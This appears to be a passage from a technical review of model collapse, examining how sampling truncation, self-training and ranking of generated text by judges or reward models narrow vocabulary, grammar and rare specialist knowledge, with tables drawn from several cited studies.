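The effect of truncation was more consistent. Srivastava compared top-p = 0.8 with no truncation, both at T = 1, in ten settings across five languages and models of up to half a billion parameters. The table gives the change in word types after nine rounds, in samples of 13,000 words (or characters, for Chinese).

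| Model | Top-p = 0.8 | No truncation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, English | −89% | −29% |
| GPT-2, German | −92% | −32% |
| GPT-2, Spanish | −90% | −10% |
| GPT-2, Hindi | −91% | −35% |
| Wenzhong-GPT2, Chinese | −78% | −58% |
| GPT-2, English, LoRA | −92% | +46% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, English, LoRA | −83% | −22% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, English, LoRA | −59% | +36% |
| SmolLM2-360M, English, LoRA | −88% | −17% |
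| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, English, LoRA | −88% | −15% |

In every setting, all three runs with truncation ended with less variety than all three runs without it on each of nine entropy measures. Perplexity on human text rose by a factor of 2.5 to 48 with truncation and by a factor of at most 4.7 without it.

The truncated models also became overconfident. In a related experiment, GPT-2's average uncertainty about the next token of a human text fell from the equivalent of 26 equally likely choices to 2.4. Over the same rounds, its perplexity on that text rose from 50 to 2,189, because the model had concentrated its probability on a few tokens and the human text often continued with others.

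Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct lost less of its vocabulary because its default configuration includes a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. The truncated model lost 59% of its word types with the penalty and 86% without it. However, its predictions worsened more with the penalty, as perplexity rose 22-fold, compared with 11-fold without it.

With milder truncation (top-p = 0.95) and no repetition penalty, the same Qwen model still lost 71% of its word types. Aboulalaâ describes top-p sampling, typically with p between 0.9 and 0.95 and often with a temperature setting, as the default in deployed conversational systems. The narrowing therefore does not depend on greedy decoding or beam search, which developers rarely use for open-ended writing.

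The severity of the damage depends on more than the decoding rule. In Srivastava's experiments with GPT-2 at top-p = 0.95, perplexity rose from 50 to 437 over nine rounds of training on only generated text. With 10% human text mixed in, it rose only to 82, although the mixed runs also had more training steps. For small models, the decoding rule largely determines whether common words become more or less frequent, while the model, its starting weights and the amount of human text influence how much vocabulary it loses.

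### Changes in grammar

A model can also start using fewer kinds of sentences. Kedzie and McKeown saw signs of this after one round of self-training on their restaurant descriptions. They generated sentences with the noise method, checked which facts each one stated, and added the ones that passed this check to the human training data. They trained a new network on the combined data and scored the grammatical complexity of its output on an eight-level scale.

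Before self-training, greedy decoding and beam search produced sentences that differed in complexity by 0.34 levels on average in one version of the network and 0.31 in another. Afterwards the difference was 0.1 or less. Kedzie and McKeown suggest that the network had concentrated its probability on fewer sentence structures. If so, switching between greedy decoding and beam search after self-training would change little. The evidence is indirect, because two sets of sentences can have the same average complexity and still differ. Kedzie and McKeown also kept only the 20 most probable of every 200 sentences, which may have helped reduce the difference.

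The same training made the descriptions more reliable. In the version that used placeholders for names, the number of missing or wrong facts in greedy output fell from 115 to zero. Fewer sentence structures may be acceptable when the task is to state a short list of facts.

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) tracked grammar over more rounds. Liu trained five models, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on their own samples up to generation 10 and counted 17 features of the text. In GPT-2's output, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" rose by 126% and hedges such as "perhaps" by 44%. Questions fell by 92%, parentheses by 57%, passive constructions by 56% and subjunctives by 53%.

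Liu explains this by structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations that a feature needs. A writer can insert "however" almost anywhere, but a passive needs an auxiliary verb and a rearranged sentence. Structures that require a model to make several correct choices may be under-represented in each new corpus. Across the five models, the rank correlation between depth and rate of decline was 0.54 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between a feature's initial frequency and its rate of decline was only 0.23. When Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text instead, the correlation with depth almost vanished.

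The depth explanation is less secure than the pooled figure suggests. For GPT-2 alone the correlation was 0.37, which could be due to chance, and in three shorter runs it was between 0.09 and 0.18. Some features also moved in opposite directions in different models. Questions, for example, rose by 44% in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. All 32 prompts were statements, which discouraged questions from the start.

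Exclamation marks, which need no grammatical structure, fell by 99%. Liu attributes this to their starting rate, 1.03 per 1,000 tokens, being too low for self-training to amplify. But hedges started at 1.16 and grew, so this explanation requires an implausibly sharp threshold between the two rates.

These results also don't refute the loss of rare words. Liu's features are categories that mostly occur many times in a corpus, while a specialist term may occur once in 30,000 tokens. The share of distinct words in short passages can rise even as the overall vocabulary shrinks. Liu reports a rise from 89% to 98% in 100-word passages. Srivastava found a similar rise from 75% to 84% at T = 1, in the same GPT-2 runs that lost 43% of their word types over longer samples.

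The decoding rule influences which grammatical features become more common. Before any self-training, GPT-2 wrote 1.6 connectives per 1,000 tokens with top-p sampling and 0.08 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding produced more passives, 13.2 per 1,000 tokens compared with 5.6 under sampling. Liu's main runs used T = 0.9, top-p = 0.95, top-k = 50 and a mild repetition penalty. In five-generation runs at T = 1 without truncation, clause-level features, such as passives and questions, fell by 27% on average, and simpler features fell by about 11%. With T = 0.7, top-p = 0.9 and top-k = 50, almost every feature declined, including the surface markers. A rise in "however" may therefore be a sign of self-training with some samplers but not others.

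## Whether rare words and specialist knowledge are actually lost

Most of the experiments on decoding rules measured models' output, which is weak evidence of their knowledge. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev proposed in December 2024 that training on the most probable answers may also harm a model's knowledge of specialist concepts.

### The Russian adaptation experiment

Tikhomirov and Chernyshev were adapting LLaMa-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to Russian. Its vocabulary splits Russian text into short pieces, called tokens, that average 2.9 characters. A model writes one token at a time, so short tokens make Russian text slow to generate and increase the computation needed. They therefore built new vocabularies with longer Russian tokens. Extended adds Russian tokens to the original set and averages 3.8 characters per token. Optimized drops the original tokens that are least common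 in Russian text before adding Russian ones, and averages 3.4 characters. Unigram replaces the whole vocabulary and averages 4.35 characters.

A model represents each token by a learned vector, so every new token needs a new vector. The researchers learned these vectors by training the base version of LLaMa-3-8B on a large, mostly Russian text collection, then transferred them to the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The new vectors did not fit this version perfectly, and its average score on a benchmark of 17 datasets fell from 0.610 to 0.597 with the Extended vocabulary, 0.598 with Optimized and 0.584 with Unigram. The researchers tried to close the gap with one round of self-calibration.

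The unmodified instruction-following model answered prompts from Saiga, a Russian instruction dataset, by greedy decoding. A larger model, LLaMa-3-70B, graded each answer for grammar and relevance on a five-point scale. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev kept the 13,531 answers that scored at least 4. Neither criterion measures specialist content, so a fluent answer in general terms could easily pass. The researchers also added 10,000 tasks in which the model copies a Wikipedia article, to stop it from reverting to the short tokens it had already learned.

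The table shows scores before and after self-calibration, and after training on the answers that come with the Saiga dataset. DaruMMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. DaruMERA combines Russian tests of reading, reasoning and basic science.

| Vocabulary | Further training | DaruMMLU | DaruMERA | Copying Russian text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | None | 0.556 | 0.501 | 0.921 |
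| Extended | Self-calibration | 0.552 | 0.512 | 0.958 |
| Extended | Saiga answers | 0.568 | 0.519 | 0.961 |
| Optimized | None | 0.555 | 0.500 | 0.928 |
| Optimized | Self-calibration | 0.550 | 0.501 | 0.950 |
| Optimized | Saiga answers | 0.555 | 0.515 | 0.971 |

Tikhomirov and Chernyshev suspect that the greedy answers promote "closed-mind reasoning" by biasing the model toward generic vocabulary, which may weaken its understanding of the rarer concepts in both tests. The scores give this little support, since DaruMMLU fell by only 0.004 and 0.005, and DaruMERA rose in both versions. They also report a significant decline with the Unigram vocabulary, but their results table has no self-calibration row for it, so readers cannot judge how large the decline was.

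The small fall in DaruMMLU could instead come from the copying tasks, which made up 42% of the training examples. In six other comparisons, the researchers added just 2,000 copying tasks to the Saiga data, and DaruMMLU fell slightly in four of them. The better results with Saiga's own answers fit the suspicion, since the prompts came from the same dataset and only the answers differed, but the Saiga training also used other settings and changed more of the model.

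Self-calibration adjusted only the token vectors and the first and last layers. It therefore seems more likely to have changed how the model processes input words and produces output words than to have deleted facts, although the results are consistent with both. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev ran a single round and did not count the words in the model's output or compare other decoding rules.

They suggest two remedies but tested neither. One is beam search, which narrowed vocabulary about as much as greedy decoding in the experiments described earlier. The other is to generate several candidate answers and have a larger model such as GPT-4 rank them.

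### Rare words and invented facts in a small model

Le looked for losses inside the model. In the test on scientific abstracts described earlier, Le compared a series of models trained only on human text with 125-million-parameter models that were restarted in each generation and whose training data included 30% fresh human text. The abstracts came from 20,700 language-technology papers, all written after the models' pretraining.

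The results are in nats, the unit of a natural logarithm, so a loss of x nats means a probability has fallen by a factor of eˣ. Words outside the 1,000 most frequent lost 0.48 nats, which is the factor of 1.6 given earlier, and the 1,000 most frequent lost 0.21 nats. If the comparison model gives a word a probability of 1%, the self-trained model would typically give it 0.62% if rare and 0.81% if frequent.

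This is far from complete forgetting, because a model that gives a word a probability of 0.62% instead of 1% has kept most of its ability to predict it. Also, many words outside the top 1,000 are not specialist terms.

Le tested knowledge more directly with the 2,000 invented facts mentioned earlier, each of which places a fictional person in one of 50 cities. In every corpus of human text, the 200 best-known people each appear hundreds of times, the next 800 a few times, and the last 1,000 about once. For each fact, Le gave the model an opening such as "X lives in" and checked which of the 50 cities it rated most probable. Random guessing would score 2%. The test resembles a multiple-choice question, so a model can pass even if it would rarely write the right city unprompted.

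Restarting models scored 11% with 10% fresh text, 19% with 30%, and 32% with 50%, against 55% for models trained only on fresh text. Part of the gap arises because the self-trained models saw fewer human sentences, but generated text may have widened it. Even after training on human text alone, the first model got only 31% of the facts about the least-mentioned people right. When such a model writes about the remaining facts, it will often name the wrong city, and the next model then trains on that mistake.

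Some wrong answers came from outdated knowledge rather than forgetting. In another version of the test, each fact had a 40% chance of changing between generations. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights then gave the current city for 28% of people and a former city for 21%, compared with 12% and 8% for models that restarted. Inheriting weights therefore preserved more knowledge, but much of it was out of date.

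Le sampled at temperature 1 without truncation in both tests, so the losses occurred without any preference for probable text. The tests do not show how much greedy decoding would add to these losses.

### Learning from a translator's best outputs

Research on machine translation has examined training on highly probable text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) describes a method in which developers train a "teacher" model on human translations, use beam search to have it translate the same source sentences again, and train a "student" model on the teacher's translations. This amounts to one round of training on the teacher's most probable outputs, although the student is a different model.

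Ding, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Lexical Choice in Non-Autoregressive Translation*, studied how training a student model on a teacher model's translations affects rare words. The Chinese name for the English town of Newmarket occurs three times in their training data. The human translations all have "Newmarket", but the teacher wrote "Newmargot", "Newmarquette" and "Newmarquite". A student trained only on the teacher's translations never sees the correct name.

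The main student models produce all the words of a translation at once, which makes them fast. They have trouble when their training data contain several good translations of one phrase. "Thank you" can be "Danke", "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and a model that picks each word separately may mix them up. The teacher's translations are more uniform, which helps prevent this, so developers want some narrowing. Training on them raised the English-to-German BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 24.6 to 27.0. But the share of low-frequency words in the output fell from 10.3% to 7.6% for English to German, from 6.7% to 4.2% for Chinese to English, and from 9.4% to 6.9% for Japanese to English.

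The same thing happened in ordinary translation models, which generate one token at a time, as language models do. The table shows the results for English-to-German translation. Accuracy is the average probability a model assigns to the correct translation of a low-frequency word.

| Student | Training translations | BLEU | Accuracy on low-frequency words (%) | Low-frequency words in output (%) |
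|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard size | Human | 27.3 | 72.5 | 9.2 |
| Standard size | Teacher's | 27.8 | 68.4 | 7.8 |
| Small | Human | 21.6 | 61.8 | 10.7 |
| Small | Teacher's | 23.5 | 59.3 | 7.1 |

Both student models improved at translation on average but got worse at rare words. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev suspected the same pattern in their own model. In the fast models, a stronger teacher made the problem worse, raising accuracy on frequent words and lowering it on rare ones.

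The accuracy measure relies on an automatic program to identify the correct translation of a word, and the program can make mistakes, though Ding and colleagues checked 576 of its choices by hand and found 96% reasonable. A more important difference from LLaMa-3-8B is that these translation models learned only from translated sentences, 2 million to 20 million pairs depending on the languages. LLaMa-3-8B had learned specialist terms from far more text before its self-calibration, so 13,531 greedy answers may do little to displace them.

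Using the human translations could also repair much of the damage. For the first half of training, Ding and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulled the fast model's word choices toward those in the original data. For English to German, the share of low-frequency words rose from 7.6% to 9.8%, accuracy on them from 68.4% to 72.4%, and BLEU from 27.0 to 27.8. *Rejuvenating Low-Frequency Words* (2021) reports similar gains from making fuller use of the original translations, in both fast and ordinary translation models. These results support the third view, because the harm shrinks when developers keep using the human data.

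### Rare findings in clinical text

In medicine, losing a rare term can mean a missed diagnosis. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 216,307 chest X-ray reports. They then trained four more generations only on generated reports, restarting from the pretrained weights each time. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-k = 50 and top-p = 0.95.

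The vocabulary of the reports shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. The team also tracked ten medical conditions. By generation 4, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports, which mostly mentioned only pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.

Every report started from the same short prompt, so nothing in the context pointed to a rare finding. A specialist term is most likely to survive when the context makes it the most probable word, so the team also had a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 write discharge instructions from each patient's own diagnoses and medicines. Even with this detailed context, retention of the patient's medicines in the instructions fell by 69% over four generations, as the model made less use of the information that might have protected rare terms. Over the same generations, practical advice, such as when to seek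 help, fell from 7.9 to 1.2 instances per 1,000 words.

Counting all distinct words can hide a decline in specialist terms, as an experiment with Qwen3-8B shows. Researchers trained the model on 1,000 records of patients with glaucoma, then retrained it on its own output. The number of distinct words rose from 11,195 to 37,456, while the frequency of terms for the types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%. Irrelevant words had replaced medical ones. A repetition penalty in the sampler may have encouraged this.

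Other clinical research has not found the same harm. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) examines a large corpus of model-written text in which long, complex patient records produced the most material, so rare diseases and brief notes carried less weight. Across three levels of training and two benchmarks, this imbalance had a small, unstable effect on rare cases that was statistically indistinguishable from its effect on common ones. The study tested uneven weighting, not repeated self-training, but its results are a reason not to infer a loss of knowledge from the make-up of a corpus alone.

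Model-written training data can improve the diagnosis of rare diseases. In *RSIMed* (2026), a fixed copy of a model writes questions from retrieved medical evidence, focusing on what the model in training still gets wrong. The larger of two versions, RSIMed-27B, diagnosed rare diseases with 51.6% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for the best setting of GPT-5.6. Its accuracy rose steadily with more training, whereas training on a fixed pool of generated questions led to collapse. The retrieved evidence supplies information from outside the model, and the choice of topics keeps rare diseases in the training data.

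### Knowledge that a model has but does not express

One of the clinical experiments can distinguish lost words from unused ones. He, Xiang and colleagues also trained a system that writes reports from X-ray images by passing the output of an image-processing network to Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Every generation was trained on the same 9,781 real images, but with its predecessor's reports, generated by beam search. The number of distinct words in the reports fell from 8,186 to 94, and the average detection rate for five critical findings fell from about 80% to 8%.

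The team trained only the image-processing side and left Llama-2's parameters unchanged, so the language model cannot have forgotten the missing words. The system had lost the connection between an image and the words that describe it. Failing to report a collapsed lung is just as dangerous for the patient, but developers might be able to repair such a connection without teaching the language model any medicine.

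The figures for individual findings are less reliable. In one analysis, detection of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the system reported a collapsed lung in 95.2% of all images, yet also classified 95.2% of images as normal. The second analysis probably counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax" as positive findings.

A test with GPT-2 also suggests that a model can retain knowledge that is missing from its output. After four generations without human text, its perplexity on real X-ray reports had risen from about 5 to 212. When real reports made up 25% of each training set, perplexity rose only to 8.2, but the model's own reports contained 43 distinct words and left out function words such as "the". The model could still predict varied human reports fairly well, although its own reports had almost none of that variety. But average perplexity depends mostly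 on common wording, so the model may still have lost some rare findings.

Ordinary decoding settings can suppress words even in a model that has never trained on its own output. In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026) chose 100 moderately rare English words, ranked between 10,000th and 40,000th in frequency, such as "crimson", "morphine" and "ovarian". For each word, they took ten passages from books published before 1919, gave a model the 256 tokens before the word, and checked whether the decoding settings would have allowed the word to come next. A word split into several tokens was allowed only if every token survived truncation.

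The Word Coverage Score is the share of the 1,000 cases in which the word was possible. The table gives the results under settings close to the developers' recommended or default settings.

| Model | Word Coverage Score (%) | Words impossible in all ten passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.0 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 17.3 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.0 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 14.4 | 43 |
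| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.4 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 5.9 | 57 |

Only the truncation makes these words impossible, so the measurement is not evidence that the models don't know them. Awad and colleagues call the words in the last column "erased", which is too strong for a test with ten passages. If every word had the same 5.9% chance of being possible in any passage, about 54% of the words would be impossible in all ten by chance, close to the 57% in the last row. For Llama, the same calculation gives only 7%, against 31% in the table, so truncation does seem to exclude some words more consistently than others.

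A low score is also not always a fault, because "red" may suit a passage as well as "crimson", and a human reader would often fail to guess the author's choice. The test would measure specialist knowledge better if only one term fitted each passage.

The last row shows Google's instruction-trained version of Gemma-4-E4B. At the same settings, it blocked 57% of the words in every passage, compared with 22% for the basic version. Further training can therefore push many words below the cut-off without removing them from the model. The effect was much smaller across all the pairs of basic and instruction-trained models, where the mean score fell from 29.0% to 27.7%.

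Self-training could cause the next model to lose such unused words, because it would learn from a corpus in which truncation had already removed them from some contexts.

### A category that keeps its count

Counting a term can also miss a loss of knowledge, because the term may survive while its typical uses disappear. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) showed this with images in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They trained a small generator on pictures of T-shirts and bags, and bags made up 20% of the real data. Each of six further training rounds used 72 real images and 56 generated ones. They added random noise to the generator's internal description of each generated image before turning that description into a picture.

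After six rounds, a separate classifier still labelled more than 20% of the output as bags. But the share of typical bags, those that scored at least as high as the median real bag, had fallen to 57.4% of its level in the real data. In each round, the noise turned some T-shirts into odd shapes that the classifier called bags, which added 2.3 percentage points to the category and hid the loss of typical bags. The noise also distorted typical bags, which lowered their share of the generated images by 3.7 points.

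Without added noise, typical bags still fell to 81.9% of their original level. The noise was artificial and the study used only one pair of categories, so its figures can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in text. But text could show the same pattern. Suppose 2% of a model's medical answers mention sarcoidosis in every generation. At first, most of those answers describe clumps of inflamed cells in the lungs, but later, most use the name for any long-lasting cough. A count of the word would stay the same even though the model had lost much of the word's meaning.

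### What a decisive test would measure

A better version of the Russian experiment would use the same prompts to train three copies of one model, one on greedy answers, one on answers sampled at T = 1, and one on human answers. The number of examples and all other settings, including any copying tasks, would be the same. Before training, the researchers would choose a list of specialist concepts and a matching list of common ones.

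After training each generation of the model, researchers would measure three things for each concept: how often the model uses the term when it is relevant, how much probability it assigns to the term in human-written sentences, and whether it can tell a correct statement about the concept from plausible wrong ones. The table shows how they might interpret the results.

| Writes the term | Predicts it in human text | Picks the correct statement | Likely explanation |
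|---|---|---|---|
| Less often | As well as before | As well as before | The decoding rule suppresses the term |
| Less often | Worse | As well as before | The model prefers other wording |
| Less often | Worse | Worse | Knowledge of the concept has weakened |
| As often as before | As well as before | Worse | The term survives but its meaning has faded |

If the model did worse at picking correct statements, the researchers could train it briefly on human text about other specialist concepts. If it then quickly recovered on the original list, that would suggest the knowledge was still present but hard for the model to use. A lasting drop in accuracy would be stronger evidence that self-training had removed the knowledge.

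The test would also need many questions. Suppose self-training changes whether the model is right on 5% of them, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The researchers would then need about 8,000 questions to distinguish a fall of 0.5 percentage points, the size of the DaruMMLU decline, from chance at the usual 95% level. With 300 specialist questions, they could detect only a fall of about 2.6 points or more.

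## Whether ranking several candidates protects rare content

Tikhomirov and Chernyshev proposed having a larger model rank several candidate answers. This can preserve a specialist term only if a generated candidate contains the term and the ranking rule chooses that candidate. Either generation or selection can fail while the other works. Yang and colleagues likewise treat generating data and selecting from it as separate stages of self-improvement.

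### Writing a rare term and choosing it

Suppose the correct answer to a medical question includes sarcoidosis, which appears in 2% of the model's samples at T = 1. If a developer draws N independent samples, the probability that at least one mentions the disease is 1 − 0.98ᴺ, or about 28% for 16 samples. The table shows how often the chosen answer mentions it under three ranking rules.

| Candidates per question | Term always ranked first (%) | Ranking unrelated to the term (%) | Term always ranked last (%) |
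|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | almost 0 |
| 16 | 28 | 2 | almost 0 |
| 64 | 73 | 2 | almost 0 |

Ranking more candidates therefore strengthens any bias in the ranking rule. Ranking by the model's own likelihood can give results close to those in the last column, because an improbable term lowers the probability of the whole answer. But an answer that names the disease could still score highest if it is short or otherwise predictable.

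No ranking rule can recover a term that the decoding rule has kept out of every candidate.

Always ranking the term first can also make it too common. If the next model reproduces the chosen answers exactly, it names sarcoidosis in 28% of samples, and the second round of ranking raises that to 99%. This is right if sarcoidosis is the only correct answer, but if the question asks for a possible cause of a long-lasting cough, the same rule would almost eliminate infection and asthma from the answers.

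Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured the two steps separately. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true values. Greedy decoding was right for 20.2% of matrices. When beam search kept 50 candidates, at least one was right for 60.4% of matrices, but the most probable candidate was right for only 19.2%. The model often produced a correct answer but usually did not rank it first. Huang and colleagues had better results when they chose the most probable of 50 answers to mathematics and logic questions, so the value of a model's own ranking depends on the task.

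### Filters that rank by likelihood

Le directly tested how ranking rules affect rare words. In the OPT-125m loop described earlier, without fresh human text, each model generated 8,000 blocks of text. Le trained the next model on the 4,000 blocks with the highest average log-probability per token, as scored by the model that generated them. After ten generations, rare-word coverage was 0.05, compared with 0.57 when Le kept a random half. The model's samples contained 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 under random selection. Both filters discarded the same amount of text, so the ranking rule caused the difference.

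A small character-level transformer showed similar damage. After six generations of keeping the most probable half of its lines, its loss on human text was 5.18 bits per character, compared with 3.93 when it kept a random half.

The word-trigram model behaved differently. The table gives Le's results for *On the Origin of Species* after 12 generations without fresh human text. For the reference filter, Le trained a second model on a separate fifth of the book and kept the sentences with the highest likelihood under that model.

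| Filter | Rare-word coverage | Perplexity, relative to generation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| Own likelihood | 0.24 | 7.9 |
| Reference model's likelihood | 0.02 | 11.2 |
| Overlap with human word sequences | 0.03 | 107.5 |

Le's explanation is that a transformer's likelihood separates whole lines more sharply than a trigram model's does. The way a trigram model calculates probabilities may be another reason. Le's model gives a weight of 0.6 to its counts of which words followed the previous two. If a pair of words occurs only once in the corpus and a rare word follows it, the model gives that rare word a probability of at least 0.6 after the same pair. A sentence copied from an unusual passage can therefore score well. A transformer shares information between contexts, so it usually gives a low probability to a word that is rare in its training data, and each such word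 lowers the block's score. Repetitive text scores highly, which would also explain the fall in distinct sequences.

The reference model has not memorized the rare words in the generated corpus. If a word is missing from the fifth of the book used to train the reference model, the model gives that word a probability below one in a million, however well it fits. The reference model never changes, so the same words are at a disadvantage in every generation. Ranking with a second model therefore protects rare words only if that model has learned them.

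Le's filters ranked passages generated without a prompt, so passages on common subjects competed with passages on rare ones. A developer who ranks several answers to each question keeps at least one per question, so the filter can't discard a whole subject. It can still replace a specialist term with a general one. Le's experiments also used no model larger than 125 million parameters.

### Rankers with outside information

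Long before large language models, researchers had evidence that a separate ranker could make self-training work. It came from parsers, programs that identify the grammatical structure of a sentence. Early attempts to train parsers on their own analyses brought little benefit unless the original parser was weak or had few annotated examples. In *Effective Self-Training for Parsing* (2006), McClosky, Charniak and Johnson added a reranker, a second model that chose among the parser's candidate analyses. They trained the system on human-annotated sentences, used it to analyse unannotated news text, and trained the parser again on the chosen analyses, which made it more accurate. They applied both techniques to new kinds of text in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (2006).

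This precedent supports ranking as a way to improve accuracy, but it offers little evidence about vocabulary. People wrote all the sentences, and the system added only their grammatical structure, so self-training could not remove a rare word from the text.

An outside judge does not have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues derive how good it must be for a task with two possible labels. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the judge keeps a correct example, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, their simple classifier learns the task perfectly if

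p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

This is the same as (1 − p)φ > pψ, meaning more correct examples than wrong ones pass the filter. If more wrong ones pass, the classifier learns the labels the wrong way round.

A judge can meet this condition on average but fail it on specialist questions, and its overall accuracy would not reveal the failure. Suppose 70 of every 100 generated answers are wrong, and a judge keeps 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The filtered data then contain 27 correct answers and 14 wrong ones. On questions about uncommon diseases, the judge might mistake unfamiliar terms for errors and keep only 30% of correct answers. The filtered data would then contain 9 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, even though the judge still rejects 80% of wrong answers.

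Feng and colleagues' matrix experiment shows how much a reliable check can help. New models trained on up to 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the model that generated the answers, but accuracy nearly doubled when the researchers kept only answers within 1% of the true values.

Their news experiment is closer to the proposal to use a stronger model as judge. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with human summaries. The fine-tuned model then summarised all the articles by greedy decoding. They selected some of these summaries for further training in one of four ways: at random, by Llama-2's own perplexity, by the perplexity of a fine-tuned Llama-3 model, or by word overlap with the human summaries.

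Selection by overlap worked best. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select summaries worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting by Llama-2's own ranking worked better, and the resulting model outperformed the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to select summaries that were easy to learn, and that the additional articles supplied new information. Easy examples may improve average performance while leaving out rare cases, and the team did not measure vocabulary.

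Both models ranked summaries by perplexity rather than by reading them and judging their content. The result is a reason to doubt that a model that writes better necessarily ranks better, but it does not test whether GPT-4 would recognise a correct specialist term. A judge's instructions would also matter, since the grading criteria in the Russian experiment gave no credit for specialist terms.

### The limits of a judge's knowledge

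Repeated filtering can move a model toward the judge's estimates, even where they are wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. In each round, the current model generates data, a judge accepts the points close enough to its estimate, and a new model trains on those points. At first, the filter can reduce error by removing noisy data. If the number of accepted points grows without limit over the rounds, the model converges to the judge's estimate.

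Ignoring sampling noise, the squared distance to that estimate after k rounds is at most ρ²ᵏ times its starting value, where ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.9, at most 1.5% of the squared distance remains after 20 rounds. A stricter verifier makes the process converge faster, but to the same point. Similarly, training a language model with a judge unfamiliar with a disease could gradually remove the model's initial knowledge of it.

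Yi and colleagues started with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. They trained a verifier on 60,000 real images and kept the 10% of generated images that it rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the generator's error score was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Progress then levelled off, partly because the verifier rejected too many of the forms that were hard to generate. With weaker verifiers, progress levelled off earlier or the generator got worse.

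The team chose the top 10% separately for each digit because digits that were easy to generate would otherwise have dominated the training set. Developers could do the same with text by ranking answers within each subject, so that answers about sarcoidosis are compared with one another and not with answers about colds.

Yi and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M to summarise news over 15 rounds. In each round, they kept the top eighth of its greedy summaries, ranked by how many words they shared with the human ones. The model's word-overlap score rose and then levelled off, while unfiltered training brought no clear gain. The human summaries supplied outside information in every round. The score counts a matching specialist term like any other matching word, so a summary could score well without the term.

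### Repeated selection by one score

Developers often use a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a model repeatedly trains on outputs selected in this way. Someone draws K outputs and picks one, with probabilities proportional to eʳ, where r is the output's reward. As K becomes very large, an output's probability changes from one round to the next as

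pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^(r(x)) / average of eʳ over the current outputs

The ratio between two answers' probabilities therefore changes by the same factor in every round, and small differences in reward build up. Suppose the only possible answers are a common one at 98% and a rare one at 2%. If their rewards are equal, the rare answer stays at 2%. If its reward is 0.1 lower than the common one's, its probability falls to 0.3% after 20 rounds. If its reward is 0.1 higher, its probability rises to 13% after 20 rounds and 53% after 40.

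Ferbach and colleagues prove that all the probability eventually moves to the outputs with the highest reward available at the start, and that outputs tied for that reward keep their original proportions. A reward model that gives every correct answer the same top score would therefore preserve their proportions, apart from losses by chance, but one that scores familiar wording even slightly higher would eventually remove the specialist wording.

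Ranking fewer candidates (a smaller K) slows the change in the model's distribution, because one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K. Adding human data in every round also limits the change. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the human distribution if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. With 16 candidates that is about 6%, although larger shares may also be safe in practice.

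They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and selected 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, the class shares still became increasingly unequal. A reward that is not designed to favour any class can thus still favour some. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the classes remained roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

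*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also reports a growing share of aeroplanes when aeroplanes were the preferred class. Adding real images brought the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited number of them did not protect the model from people who deliberately selected misleading examples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to preferences that change with the model's output, and identifies loss of diversity as a risk there too. If readers grow used to general wording and rate it more highly, the reward for a specialist term could fall.

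Performance can also decline when a reward model filters the samples in every round. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), performance rose and then fell when the number of samples per round stayed constant. Increasing the number each round made the model more resistant to collapse, though some runs still declined after very long training. These results measure task performance, not the survival of rare words.

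### Narrow reference data

A developer can also rank generated text by how closely it matches a set of trusted human examples. This works badly when the examples omit rare cases. If a small clinic's records include no patients with sarcoidosis, for instance, a filter that keeps the generated records most like the clinic's own would treat a correct description of the disease as an outlier.

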